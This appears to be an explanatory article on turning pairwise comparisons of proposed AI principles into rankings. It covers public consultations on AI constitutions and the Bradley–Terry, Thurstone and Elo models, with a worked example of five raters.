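# Aggregating pairwise comparisons of proposed AI principles into rankings

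## From single comparisons to a table of wins

Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, often write down how a model should behave. A principle is one short statement of this kind, such as "admit uncertainty", and a constitution is the set of principles that a developer uses to train or guide a model. The word "constitution" entered the field with Constitutional AI, a training method from the company Anthropic. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the method's two stages. In the first, the model drafts an answer and then rewrites it to better fit a principle drawn from the constitution. After several rounds with further principles, the last version becomes a training example. In the second stage, a language model reads a prompt, some of the principles and two candidate answers,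 and its preference between the answers is used as the signal for further training.

A constitution can also be used to grade answers. *Apertus* (2025), the paper on an open language model from Switzerland, describes giving another language model the full text of an eleven-article charter and having it grade answers on controversial topics on a scale of 1 to 9.

The inventors of Constitutional AI say they wrote their principles in a "fairly ad-hoc" way for research purposes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, argues that the public can understand and debate a set of principles much more easily than the opaque choices of hired workers. Several groups have therefore asked members of the public which principles they want. Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) splits any such exercise into three decisions: whose views count, how to find out what those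 views are, and how to combine them. Baum argues that designers cannot avoid these decisions, because society has no single aggregate view and different procedures produce different aggregates.

### Why two at a time

In the simplest survey, people see one principle at a time and rate how far they agree with it. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) did this with 50 participants, each of whom rated six principles on five-point scales. But sensible principles nearly all rate well. When the Apertus team put its eleven articles to 163 Swiss residents, an average of 97.3% of those who took a side agreed, and even the least popular article, on the limits of professional advice, reached 92.6%. The articles separated more clearly when respondents ordered them by importance. Standards of knowledge and reasoning came far ahead of the rest, and collective decision-making was among the lowest. Preventing harm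 had come first on the rating scale, with 91.3% answering "always/definitely yes". People can evidently endorse one principle most firmly and still consider another more important.

Ratings also depend on how each person uses the scale. Goldberger and Rudi (2026) point out in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different evaluators. Choosing one item over another, by contrast, has a plain meaning. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, raters' average marks ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme marks (1 or 5) from 10% to 81%. Raters who compared pairs agreed somewhat better, with correlations between one rater's order and the group's of 0.78 to 0.92, against 0.71 to 0.87 for single marks.

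Other experiments also support comparing items over scoring them. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) ran seven tasks with 100 workers each and randomly assigned every worker to score items or compare them. Orderings derived from scores very often contained more errors than direct comparisons, and scoring typically took longer. *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016) had workers judge ten paintings by three methods and then asked which of the resulting orders fitted their taste. They chose the pairwise order most often, 243 times against 98 for an order built from freely chosen numbers, though it required 45 answers instead of ten. None of this work used AI principles, and the advantage of comparisons is conditional. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that comparisons give better estimates when they are sufficiently less noisy than scores.

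Asking everyone to order the whole list, as the Swiss respondents did, is feasible with eleven items. With a hundred it is a chore, and many people will stop halfway. Salganik and Levy (2012, *Wiki surveys*) built the website All Our Ideas around pairs partly for this reason, since a respondent can answer two questions or two hundred and every answer is usable. They add that a forced choice stops people from saying that everything matters equally. Using pairs also makes the result harder to rig, because the site picks them and a campaigner may wait a long time for a favourite to appear.

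The drawback of pairwise comparison is that the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of principles. A list of *n* principles has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs: 3 for three principles, 55 for eleven, and 4,950 for a hundred. New York City's government used All Our Ideas to collect ideas for a greener city and received 31,893 responses from 1,436 people. Residents' suggestions had expanded the list from 25 ideas to 269, which make 36,046 pairs, so the average pair got less than one response. Goldberger and Rudi suggest first using ratings, which take less effort, to find the plausible candidates, and then using comparisons to order them.

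*Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024) raises the more basic objection that pairwise comparison may be of little use where options can carry equal weight and the decision is not zero-sum. A constitution is only partly zero-sum. It can include both "admit uncertainty" and "explain your reasons", and a rater who picks one has not rejected the other. The choice is meaningful when the list must stay short, or when two principles conflict over the same answer and the model has to favour one. If raters are asked "which matters more?" without being told which of these situations is meant, each has to guess.

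### The table

Suppose five raters consider three principles:

- A: "admit uncertainty"
- B: "explain your reasons"
- C: "respect the user's choices"

Two raters order them A, B, C, from most to least important. The other three order them C, A, B.

Every ranking contains a set of comparisons. A rater who ranks three principles A, B, C has placed A over B, A over C and B over C. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) notes that a ranking of *k* items implies *k*(*k* − 1)/2 comparisons. Any method that works on comparisons therefore also works on rankings. However, a set of comparisons can't always be turned into a ranking, because a rater who sees the pairs one at a time may choose A over B, B over C and then C over A, and no ranking fits all three answers. The comparisons within a ranking are also not independent evidence, since A over B and B over C already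 imply A over C.

Five raters who each judge three pairs make fifteen comparisons. Each cell of the table shows how many raters prefer the row's principle to the column's.

| | over A | over B | over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** admit uncertainty | – | 5 | 2 |
| **B** explain your reasons | 0 | – | 2 |
| **C** respect the user's choices | 3 | 3 | – |

So A beats B by 5 to 0, C beats A by 3 to 2, and C beats B by 3 to 2. Dividing a cell by the number of raters gives a win share, which is 60% for C against A. With a large random sample, this share approaches the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers one item to the other. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that most of the methods they survey take only these probabilities as input. The table doesn't record who made each comparison, so these methods can't distinguish these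 five people from fifteen strangers who answered one question each and produced the same numbers.

C wins a majority against each of its rivals, which makes it the Condorcet winner. But two of the five raters put C last, while nobody puts A last, and A has the only unanimous victory in the table. A method that adds up wins over all rivals, such as the Borda score, takes this into account. Which principle should come first is therefore still undecided, even though the ballots are complete and everyone has answered honestly.

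### Scores, rankings and sets

Pairwise comparisons can be aggregated into scores, a ranking, or a chosen set, and it helps to know which is needed. A score attaches a number to each principle. Salganik and Levy, for instance, score an idea by the estimated chance, out of 100, that it beats a randomly chosen idea for a randomly chosen respondent. A ranking keeps only the order, so a narrow lead looks the same as a large one. A chosen set records only which principles were selected.

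Voting theory distinguishes procedures by what they produce. A social welfare function combines the voters' rankings into one group ranking, while a social choice function picks a single winner. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, defines both. Other rules elect several winners at once. Goldberger and Rudi study the task of finding the best *k* items, where the only possible mistakes are including an item that does not belong and leaving out one that does, so effort spent on the exact order within the chosen group is wasted.

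The right form for the result depends on how the developer will use it. Constitutional AI, as Conitzer and colleagues describe it, draws principles from the list one after another during the rewriting stage. If every principle is equally likely to be drawn, this stage is affected by which principles are on the list but not by their order. A developer who wants to tell the model which principle prevails in a conflict needs a ranking, and one who wants to draw some principles more often than others needs something closer to scores.

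### Noise or real disagreement

Three raters prefer C to A and two prefer A to C. The split may be noise, meaning that one answer is correct for everybody, each rater sees it imperfectly, and the minority made a mistake or answered carelessly. Or the raters may hold different values, and all five answered correctly for themselves. Adding raters brings the ranking closer to the truth if the split is noise, but if their values differ, it only measures the split more exactly, and ranking the principles still requires a rule for whose preference prevails.

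According to Halpern and colleagues, the standard way of training models on human comparisons relies on the noise reading. It treats the people making comparisons as interchangeable and their conflicting answers as errors in applying one common standard. They argue that when people really disagree, the fitting procedure becomes a voting rule, even though nobody chose it for that purpose.

Baum's reasons for consulting the public divide in a similar way. One is the wisdom of crowds, the hope that many people together will get closer to a good answer than a few designers would. The other is procedural, that people should have a say in what affects them. Baum sees a tension between the two, because judging whether an answer is good requires a standard from outside the crowd, and a designer who supplies that standard has already made the choice that the procedure was meant to leave to the public.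 It is hard to say what the standard would be for a question such as whether candour about uncertainty matters more than respect for a user's choices, so the noise reading needs more defence here than it would for a count of objects in a photograph.

Can the data decide between the readings? Not if they consist of anonymous forced choices. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this with a small model. Write +1 when a rater picks C over A and −1 for the opposite. Imagine asking one rater the same question many times, and call that rater's average answer *m*. The average of *m* over all raters is μ, and the share of raters who pick C is then (1 + μ)/2. The variance of *m* between raters is τ, which measures lasting disagreement. A further quantity, α, is the share of responses that are really "can't say" or "neither" and that the survey forces into a coin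 toss. Take an even split, so that μ = 0. At least three different populations could lie behind it:

- everyone wavers and answers at random (τ = 0, α = 0);
- two firm camps of equal size face each other (τ = 1, α = 0);
- nobody has a view, and the form made them pick (τ = 0, α = 1).

The counts are identical in all three. A 60–40 split like the one between C and A has μ = 0.2, and if it held across a whole population, τ could be anything from 0 to 0.96. The counts determine τ only when they are unanimous, as in A against B.

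Two changes to the survey would resolve it. The first is to ask some raters the same question twice. Saravanan and colleagues show that the rate at which two different raters disagree, minus the rate at which one rater disagrees with himself, equals τ/2. In the two-camp population, different raters disagree half the time and no rater contradicts himself, so the gap is one half and τ is 1. Where everyone wavers, both rates are one half and the gap is zero. The gap is also zero where nobody has a view, so the second change is to add an option to abstain, which measures α directly. They tested their results only on artificial data built to match the theory, and their model assumes that, given a rater's lasting view, the second answer doesn't depend on the first. People who remember their first answer would look firmer than they are. All Our Ideas already has an "I can't decide" button, and Salganik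 and Levy list repeated pairs among the checks still to be done.

Noise and disagreement can occur together. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method that jointly estimates each annotator's reliability and a separate answer for each subgroup of annotators, so that it can discount carelessness without erasing a minority's view. The method needs data on which subgroup each annotator belongs to, which a table of wins alone doesn't include.

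When real disagreement remains, the choice of voting rule can change the ranking. Conitzer and colleagues give an example of 23 ballots over three alternatives where three well-known voting rules each rank a different alternative first.

### Principles as voters

So far, the principles have been the items and people the voters, but some of the literature reverses this. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat each principle as a voter that compares two responses from a model. One response may rank higher on helpfulness and the other on harmlessness, and a rule must combine these comparisons. The mathematics overlaps, but the aim here is to decide which response the model should give once the principles are in place. There may be only three "voters", so it is realistic to consider cases where they all agree. Conitzer and colleagues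 note that one problem can follow the other, with people choosing the principles that are then used to judge the responses.

A good result at the earlier stage does not determine the result at the later one. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied the same list of principles once through a language model acting as judge and once through a majority vote. The two procedures agreed on 73% of cases.

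## Public exercises that asked people what AI should do

Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans compared pairs of statements about how to make AI safe. The Collective Intelligence Project, a US nonprofit that runs public consultations on AI, organised the exercise and described the method and results in *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). The sample matched national census figures on age, gender, income and region. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was a "committed audience", meaning it agreed to meet some participants and respond to the findings. According to Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley?*, the organisers took no money from developers and kept editorial control.

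The question was about making AI safe for the public, and each statement completed the phrase "I want to make sure…" The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements on the final list, and participants added the other 44. The organisers wrote theirs with safety tests in mind, covering which risks matter, whom they affect, and who should measure and reduce them. They removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything off topic. They also removed statements that nobody could act on, such as one saying that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all, so the ranking doesn't measure support for stopping work on AI.

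People compared the statements on the website All Our Ideas, which gives each one a score from 0 to 100. A score of 50 means that a statement wins about as often as it loses. These are the five highest and five lowest, in shortened form:

| Statement | Score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand what AI systems are; overreliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI a positive for society | 66 |
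| Controls check facts, detect hate speech and planned violence, and block harmful questions | 64 |
| AI is used to help people, not hurt them | 64 |
| AI is not used for subversive purposes, and its developers are transparent | 63 |
| People don't get overly attached to chatbots as friends or partners | 37 |
| The model "does just repeat what the person using it will agree with" | 37 |
| AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons | 35 |
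| AI should be free to speak as it wishes, as people are | 33 |
| Get rid of regulations and let it run wild | 20 |

The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people want regulation and "categorically reject" a Wild West. Regulation did score far higher than its absence, but the call to regulate AI like nuclear weapons finished third from last, so the strictest version had little support either. Some of the wording makes the results harder to interpret. The highest-scoring statement combines two concerns, public understanding and overreliance, and a vote for it could reflect either. The statement about repeating what the user will agree with is probably missing a "not". If participants saw it in that form, its low score isn't evidence of how much they mind flattery.

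The organisers also sorted the statements into 15 categories and averaged the scores in each. Oversight, understanding and governance scored higher than every specific risk, and misuse scored highest among the risks. The averages for oversight and understanding are less reliable because each category contains only five statements. The published category sizes also add up to 166, not 136, and the organisers don't explain the difference.

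Participants wrote all of the top five statements, although they had contributed fewer than a third of the total. If authorship made no difference, that would happen about three times in a thousand. Salganik and Levy found a similar pattern in two earlier surveys on the same site, where the public supplied eight and seven of the top ten ideas. They explained that the public's ideas scored lower on average, but there were many of them and their scores varied more. Numbers can't explain the 2023 result, because the public's statements were the minority. Their breadth may explain it instead. "Used to help (not hurt) people" includes most of the narrower concerns on the list, and it is hard to vote against.

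### The roundtable and OpenAI's response

People choosing between two statements can't give their reasons, so the organisers also arranged a discussion between OpenAI and six participants. More than 300 of the 1,000 had wanted a follow-up conversation, according to *Alignment Assemblies*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review nine months into the programme. The organisers contacted the first few who responded, checked in short calls that they were serious, and picked six. Such a group can't represent the 1,000, but it helped explain the top statement. The six used "overreliance" to mean both that people might lose the habit of thinking critically and that they might trust systems that are often wrong. One compared it to satellite navigation, which has left people unable to remember routes. Another learned only at the discussion that chatbots do not generally learn directly from their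 conversations with users.

The organisers made six recommendations, including tests for overreliance and monitoring of models after release. OpenAI replied that it agreed overreliance needed more thorough evaluation, and pointed to work already under way. Democracy Technologies notes that in its reply OpenAI named no specific steps taken as a result. The organisers had stated a larger ambition in their overview of the programme, also titled *Alignment Assemblies*, where they promised that the results would inform model evaluations and release criteria.

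OpenAI also said it had sent the poll to some ChatGPT users. The published method describes only the representative sample, and it is unclear whether the ChatGPT users' votes were included in the same ranking.

### How All Our Ideas turns votes into scores

Respondents on All Our Ideas can submit new statements between votes, and each statement joins the pool once the survey's creator approves it. In the New York survey, the mayor's office approved 244 of the 464 submitted.

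Items added late would collect few votes if the site drew every pair with equal probability. Salganik and Levy therefore weight each pair by 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of votes it already has. A pair with no votes is ten times as likely to appear as a pair with nine. They also cap each pair's chance of appearing at about 5% so that the site doesn't show the same pair repeatedly.

The site also ignores any vote that comes straight after a click on the "I can't decide" button. In an earlier survey, a respondent kept clicking that button until a favourite idea appeared, then voted for it.

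Salganik and Levy's full method estimates a statement's chance of beating a random rival in two steps. The first estimates how much each respondent values each statement. Write θ<sub>*ja*</sub> for the value that respondent *j* places on statement *a*. Then

P(*j* picks *a* over *b*) = Φ(θ<sub>*ja*</sub> − θ<sub>*jb*</sub>),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any difference into a probability. If the two values are equal, the probability is 50%, and if *a* is ahead by 1, it is 84%. Statisticians call this the Thurstone–Mosteller model. With a logistic curve in place of Φ it becomes the Bradley–Terry model, and Salganik and Levy note that the two give practically the same estimates.

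Most respondents never see most of the statements. To fill the gaps, the method assumes that people's values for a given statement follow a normal distribution around a common average. A respondent's estimates are based mostly on other people's choices after two answers, and largely on their own after many.

The second step averages the probabilities over all respondents and all rivals:

score of *a* = 100 × average of Φ(θ<sub>*ja*</sub> − θ<sub>*jb*</sub>) over every respondent *j* and rival *b*.

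Fitting this model took about 36 hours for each of the two surveys that Salganik and Levy analysed, which is far too slow for a live website. The site therefore displays a simpler score. A statement with *w* wins and *l* losses scores 100 × (*w* + 1)/(*w* + *l* + 2), so a new statement starts at 50, and one with three wins and one loss has 67. This score is a smoothed win share and is closely related to the Borda score.

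In both surveys the simple and full scores correlated at about 0.95, but the simple score has two weaknesses. A person who votes a hundred times has a hundred times the influence of a person who votes once, and a win over a weak idea counts as much as a win over a strong one. The full model corrects both, but its estimates of missing opinions can be misleading. Salganik and Levy imagine a survey in which vegans love bicycles, everyone else hates them, and vegans vote more often. The model would estimate the missing opinions on bike racks mostly from vegans' votes.

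The scores reported by the Collective Intelligence Project are almost certainly the site's live scores, which would mean the top statement won about twice for each time it lost. The project describes them as the ratio of wins to losses, but a score of 67 would then mean 67 wins for every loss.

### How firm the 2023 ranking is

*AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), by Citizens Foundation, the organisation behind the platform, describes the result as "a defensible ranking". The report gives neither the total number of votes, which would be needed to defend the ranking, nor a margin of error.

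If each of the 1,000 participants cast 20 votes, each of the 136 statements would appear about 294 times, and a score near 65 would have a margin of error of five or six points. The top five statements are only four points apart, so chance could explain the gap between the first and the fifth, even with 50 votes per person. The gap between 67 and 20 is too large to be due to chance at any plausible number of votes. The exercise is therefore good evidence about which statements belong near the top and bottom, but poor evidence about the order of statements with similar scores. Salganik and Levy printed 95% intervals for the leading ideas in their own surveys, so such intervals can be calculated from this kind of site's data.

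Every score is also relative to the rest of the list, a limitation that more votes would not fix. The statement about emotional attachment to chatbots lost nearly two-thirds of its comparisons, but nearly all participants may have supported it and still thought misinformation or violence more pressing. For the same reason, the claim that people "categorically reject" an unregulated market goes slightly beyond the data, however likely it is to be true. Finding out whether people reject a statement requires asking them about it on its own.

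### Votes on one principle at a time

Later in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked people to vote on individual statements. *Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2024 paper by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, describes how they gathered principles from the public and trained a model on them. According to Anthropic's 2023 blog post of the same name, the team debated using All Our Ideas, a platform for pairwise comparisons, until the launch and abandoned a working prototype at the last minute. They chose Polis, where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one statement at a time, mainly because both organisations had already worked with the people who run it.

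The 1,002 participants, US adults somewhat familiar with generative AI, contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators kept 275 of the statements. Those they removed included requests for things training could not deliver, such as reporting crimes. If participants had compared statements in pairs, the 275 statements would have formed 37,675 pairs, and the same number of votes would have averaged about one per pair.

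To choose among the 275, Huang and colleagues used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis first places participants on a two-dimensional map according to how they voted and then divides them into clusters. Here it found two. The consensus score of a statement *s* is the product, over the groups *g*, of the estimated chance that a member of the group agrees with it:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*).

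If 95% of one group and 55% of the other agree with a statement, its score is 0.52, compared with 0.72 if 85% of both agree. Multiplying the groups' agreement rates lowers the score of a statement that one group dislikes, even when its total support is high.

The team had no natural cut-off for the list of public statements, so they took statements from the top until they had 95, the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. They feared that a constitution of a very different length might disrupt the training. The last statement included had a score of 0.723. They then merged overlapping statements and reworded each as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Democracy Technologies reports that the final number of principles was 75.

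The procedure required more than majority support, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes it as a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose would govern everyone. Neither factor in the product can exceed 1, so a score of 0.723 requires at least 72.3% agreement within each group. Two statements that majority rule would have adopted were left out because the two groups disagreed about them. One was that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities (56% in favour, 25% against), and the other was that it should address historical injustices (58% in favour, 27% against). The objection to this outcome is that a minority could block what most people wanted.

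Most statements were far less divisive, with the shares agreeing and disagreeing about 75 percentage points apart for a typical one. The votes are therefore good for excluding unpopular principles but less useful for ordering popular ones. Participants did not have to say whether respect matters more than accuracy, and the finished constitution has no order of priority. Huang and colleagues mention that they could have kept every statement and drawn the popular ones more often during training, using the scores as weights.

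The constitution made some difference to the model. The team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one public and one written by Anthropic. The model with the public constitution was less biased in all nine categories of a standard test of social bias, while the two performed about equally in language and mathematics. It is less certain whether either model followed its constitution, because the team had no direct measure of that.

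### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that such a list is too vague to guide a model. Several principles may apply to the same answer, and nothing in the list settles which one should take priority. They also doubt that people who approve a comment such as "The AI should be fun" all have the same value in mind.

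Their alternative goes back to comparing pairs but changes what people compare. They recruited a representative sample of 500 Americans and used three deliberately divisive prompts, including a request for advice about abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what matters in answering the prompt and summarised the answer on a "values card". Each card describes what to pay attention to when choosing a response, such as whether the model can encourage the person to make their own choice without imposing any other agenda. Participants then looked at two cards and judged which value was wiser in that situation.

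Each judgement links a context, a value and another value that the participant considers wiser. The links form what Klingefjord and colleagues call a moral graph, and the values that participants judge wisest rise to the top. These often came from people with relevant experience. On the abortion prompt, for example, values from women who had sought advice about abortion tended to rank highly, though nobody had designated them as experts. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value had not been judged wisest. These figures are evidence that people accept the procedure, but they can't establish that the top-ranked values are wiser.

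This design compares principle-like statements directly, and it avoids the ambiguity of asking "which matters more?" in the abstract, because everyone has the same situation in mind. But participants judge which value is wiser, which is different from judging which is more important. They can concede that someone else's value is wiser than their own, which a vote on priorities doesn't prompt them to do. The judgements also depend on context: a value judged wiser for advice on abortion may be judged less wise for advice on disciplining a child. The graph therefore isn't a general ranking of principles, and its three prompts cover only a small part of what people ask a chatbot.

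### Ranking responses and inferring the rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which participants ranked AI responses without seeing any principles. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed between five and 20 prompts on which reasonable people might differ, ranking four candidate responses to each prompt and explaining the order. Each ranking implies six pairwise comparisons between responses.

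OpenAI compared these preferences with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It gave the Spec to a reasoning model and had it rank the same responses. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. If agreement means putting two responses in the same order, random guessing would agree 50% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

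OpenAI used two methods to draft changes to the Spec based on those gaps. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes, and kept those that made the ranker agree more closely with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher caught subtleties that the automated method missed, including one in a conversation about indirect suicidal intent, but reading by hand won't scale to many more participants. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they were impractical.

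OpenAI acknowledges several limitations. It chose the prompts, and participants had to read English. The ranker had already been trained on human preference data, so some of the 80% may reflect that training rather than the text of the Spec. A different underlying model might also interpret the same text differently. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the proposed rules matched what they had meant.

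That last gap is serious, because many rules can explain the same ranking. Someone who puts a cautious answer first may value caution or honesty about uncertainty, or may have disliked the tone of the alternatives. OpenAI also acknowledges that participants judged each case in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. It gives the example of a participant who might approve of erotica in a particular response without having considered children's safety or emotional reliance.

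## Fitting a hidden score to each principle by gradient descent

When a survey has a long list of principles, most pairs get few votes or none, so any ranking depends on inferring how those pairs would compare. One way to do this is to fit a model in which every principle has a hidden score, and the difference between two scores determines how likely one principle is to beat the other. A computer then searches for the scores that best explain the votes. Developers of language models use the same method to turn people's choices between chatbot answers into a training signal.

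### The case for a model

Suppose people prefer A to B by two to one and B to C by three to one, and nobody has compared A with C. In the most common model the odds multiply, so people should prefer A to C by six to one, or 86% of the time.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount an argument for multiplying the odds that Jech published in 1983. Suppose A beats B with probability 2/3 and B beats C with probability 3/4. Jech compares A with C through B. He counts A as beating C if A beats B and B beats C, which has probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. He counts C as beating A if C beats B and B beats A, which has probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. He ignores the mixed results, so the odds that A beats C are six to one, the product of two to one and three to one. Jech claimed that this was the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete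 tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues find a little bold.

A model also has far fewer unknowns than a table of pairs. The 136 statements in the 2023 survey on AI risk form 9,180 pairs, but a model needs only 135 numbers to place their scores relative to one another. Every vote on a statement therefore helps to place it against all the others, including those it was never compared with.

Simulations support this argument when votes are scarce. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) assigned a true score to each of 100 imaginary items and generated noisy comparisons between them. With about 550 comparisons of random pairs, fitted scores tracked the true scores more closely than win counts did. A method that chose each new pair based on earlier results did better still. However, giving every item a true score suits a model that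 estimates one, and such a score may not exist if raters hold different values.

Data from real contests support this. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, predicted matches among 7,245 tennis players, who had played about 52 matches each. They measured error by average logistic loss, which is 0.693 for always predicting 50%. Predictions based on the two players' past matches against each other did barely better, at 0.682, while predictions based on a single rating per player scored 0.624.

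### The probability, the loss and the gradient

Write *s*<sub>A</sub> for the score of principle A. The Bradley–Terry model gives the chance that A beats B as

P(A beats B) = σ(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

Two principles with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scored principle's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that the higher-scored principle wins. Because only differences matter, adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so analysts often fix the average at zero. Ernst Zermelo devised the model for chess in the late 1920s, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

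The loss measures how badly a set of scores fits the votes. For one comparison it is

log(1 + e<sup>−(*s*<sub>winner</sub> − *s*<sub>loser</sub>)</sup>).

The loss is 0.13 if the winner's score was 2 higher than the loser's, and 2.13 if it was 2 lower. The total loss is the sum over all comparisons, and the scores that minimise it are the ones that make the actual votes most probable.

Gradient descent starts from any set of scores and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that reduces the loss. The gradient for principle *i* is simple:

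gradient for *i* = expected wins of *i* − observed wins of *i*,

where the expected wins are the sum, over all rivals *j*, of the number of comparisons between *i* and *j* times σ(*s<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>j</sub>*). Descent moves against the gradient. It raises the score of a principle that has won more often than the current scores predict and lowers the score of one that has won less often. Fitting stops when observed and expected wins match for every principle.

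The loss has at most one lowest point, so different algorithms reach the same scores and differ only in speed. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, tested two of them on a *Washington Post* poll hosted by All Our Ideas, in which readers judged which of two politicians had had the worse week. Zermelo's original procedure took about 54 rounds to fit 76,632 comparisons, and Newman's took about eight. A plain Bradley–Terry fit therefore takes much less computation than Salganik and Levy's full model.

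Hamilton and colleagues also give a reason to choose this formula over others. Of all the sets of probabilities that make each principle's expected wins equal its observed wins, the Bradley–Terry probabilities have the greatest entropy, or uncertainty. Roughly speaking, they add the fewest further assumptions. The argument depends on total wins being the right thing to match.

### Fitting the five raters

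In the five-rater example, A ("admit uncertainty") won 7 of its 10 comparisons, C ("respect the user's choices") won 6 and B ("explain your reasons") won 2. If every score starts at zero, each principle's expected number of wins is 5, half its comparisons. The first step changes the scores in proportion to actual minus expected wins, which is +2 for A, +1 for C and −3 for B.

With a step size of 0.1, the scores become 0.2 for A, 0.1 for C and −0.3 for B. Expected wins are now 5.74, 5.37 and 3.89. These are closer to the observed 7, 6 and 2, so the next step is smaller. After about 20 steps the scores settle near 0.62 for A, 0.31 for C and −0.93 for B.

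Newman interprets a score by raising e to that power, which gives the principle's odds of beating an imaginary average rival with a score of zero. A's odds are 1.85 to 1, or a 65% chance of winning. C has a 58% chance and B a 28% chance.

The predictions for the actual pairs are less satisfactory:

| Pair | Raters' choices | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 100% | 82% |
| A over C | 40% | 58% |
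| C over B | 60% | 78% |

The model predicts that A will win 4.12 comparisons against B and 2.88 against C. These add up to the required 7, but the raters actually gave A 5 wins against B and 2 against C. The model gives A a better than even chance against C, although three of the five raters chose C.

### Why one line of scores cannot reproduce the table

Giving each principle a single score cannot fit this table. C beat both A and B 60% of the time, so its score would have to be 0.41 above each of theirs. A and B would then have equal scores and should split their comparisons evenly, but all five raters chose A over B.

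Hamilton and colleagues state the general condition, known as the product rule. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in three separate comparisons must equal the chance that A beats C, C beats B and B beats A. In the table, these chances are 1 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and 0.4 × 0.6 × 0 = 0. In the fitted model, both are 0.078.

Suppose three of the fifteen answers change. One rater switches from A to B, another from B to C, and another from C to A. Every principle keeps the same number of wins, so the fitted scores stay the same. But A now beats C by 3 to 2 and replaces C as the Condorcet winner. With a fixed number of comparisons per pair, the scores depend only on total wins, so a fit to a complete table gives the same order as the Borda score.

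The model can reasonably predict A over C, despite the three-to-two majority for C, if the five raters are imperfectly perceiving one right answer. A single changed vote would reverse that majority, whereas A's unanimous win over B is stronger evidence, and B did reasonably well against C. But if 5,000 raters split in the same proportions, the preference for C would be well established, and the model would still predict the opposite. With other losses, gradient descent can follow majorities instead.

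### A normal curve, and ties

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a similar model in 1927, in which a rater's impression of each item varies around a true strength and the rater picks the item that makes the stronger impression. Variation that follows a normal curve gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model used by All Our Ideas' designers, while variation that follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on one side, gives Bradley–Terry. Hamilton and colleagues explain the difference by treating each impression as the product of many small stimuli. Averaging the stimuli leads to Thurstone–Mosteller, and taking the strongest one leads to Bradley–Terry.

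Fitted to the five raters, the normal version predicts that A beats B 83% of the time, A beats C 59% and C beats B 77%, each within about a percentage point of the logistic version. It also places the principles on a line, so it has the same problem with this table. Its expected wins differ slightly from the observed wins, which the logistic version matches exactly. For A, the normal version predicts 7.1 wins.

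Some surveys let people call a pair equal. The simplest treatment counts a tie as half a win for each side. Newman also describes a model by Davidson that gives ties their own probability:

P(tie) = 2ν√(π<sub>A</sub>π<sub>B</sub>) / (π<sub>A</sub> + π<sub>B</sub> + 2ν√(π<sub>A</sub>π<sub>B</sub>)),

where π<sub>A</sub> is e raised to the power of A's score and ν, which the fit estimates along with the scores, controls how common ties are. If ν is one half, evenly matched principles tie a third of the time, and ties become rarer as the scores move apart.

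Both treatments count a tie as evidence that two principles have similar scores. That is reasonable for a button labelled "equally important" but doubtful for one labelled "I can't decide", which people may press because they have no view on either principle. Leaving "I can't decide" answers out of the fit is safer.

### Elo: one step per comparison

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo developed for chess, updates scores after every result. If the current scores gave the winner a probability *p* of winning, the winner's score rises by *K*(1 − *p*) and the loser's falls by the same amount, so an upset changes the scores more than an expected result does.

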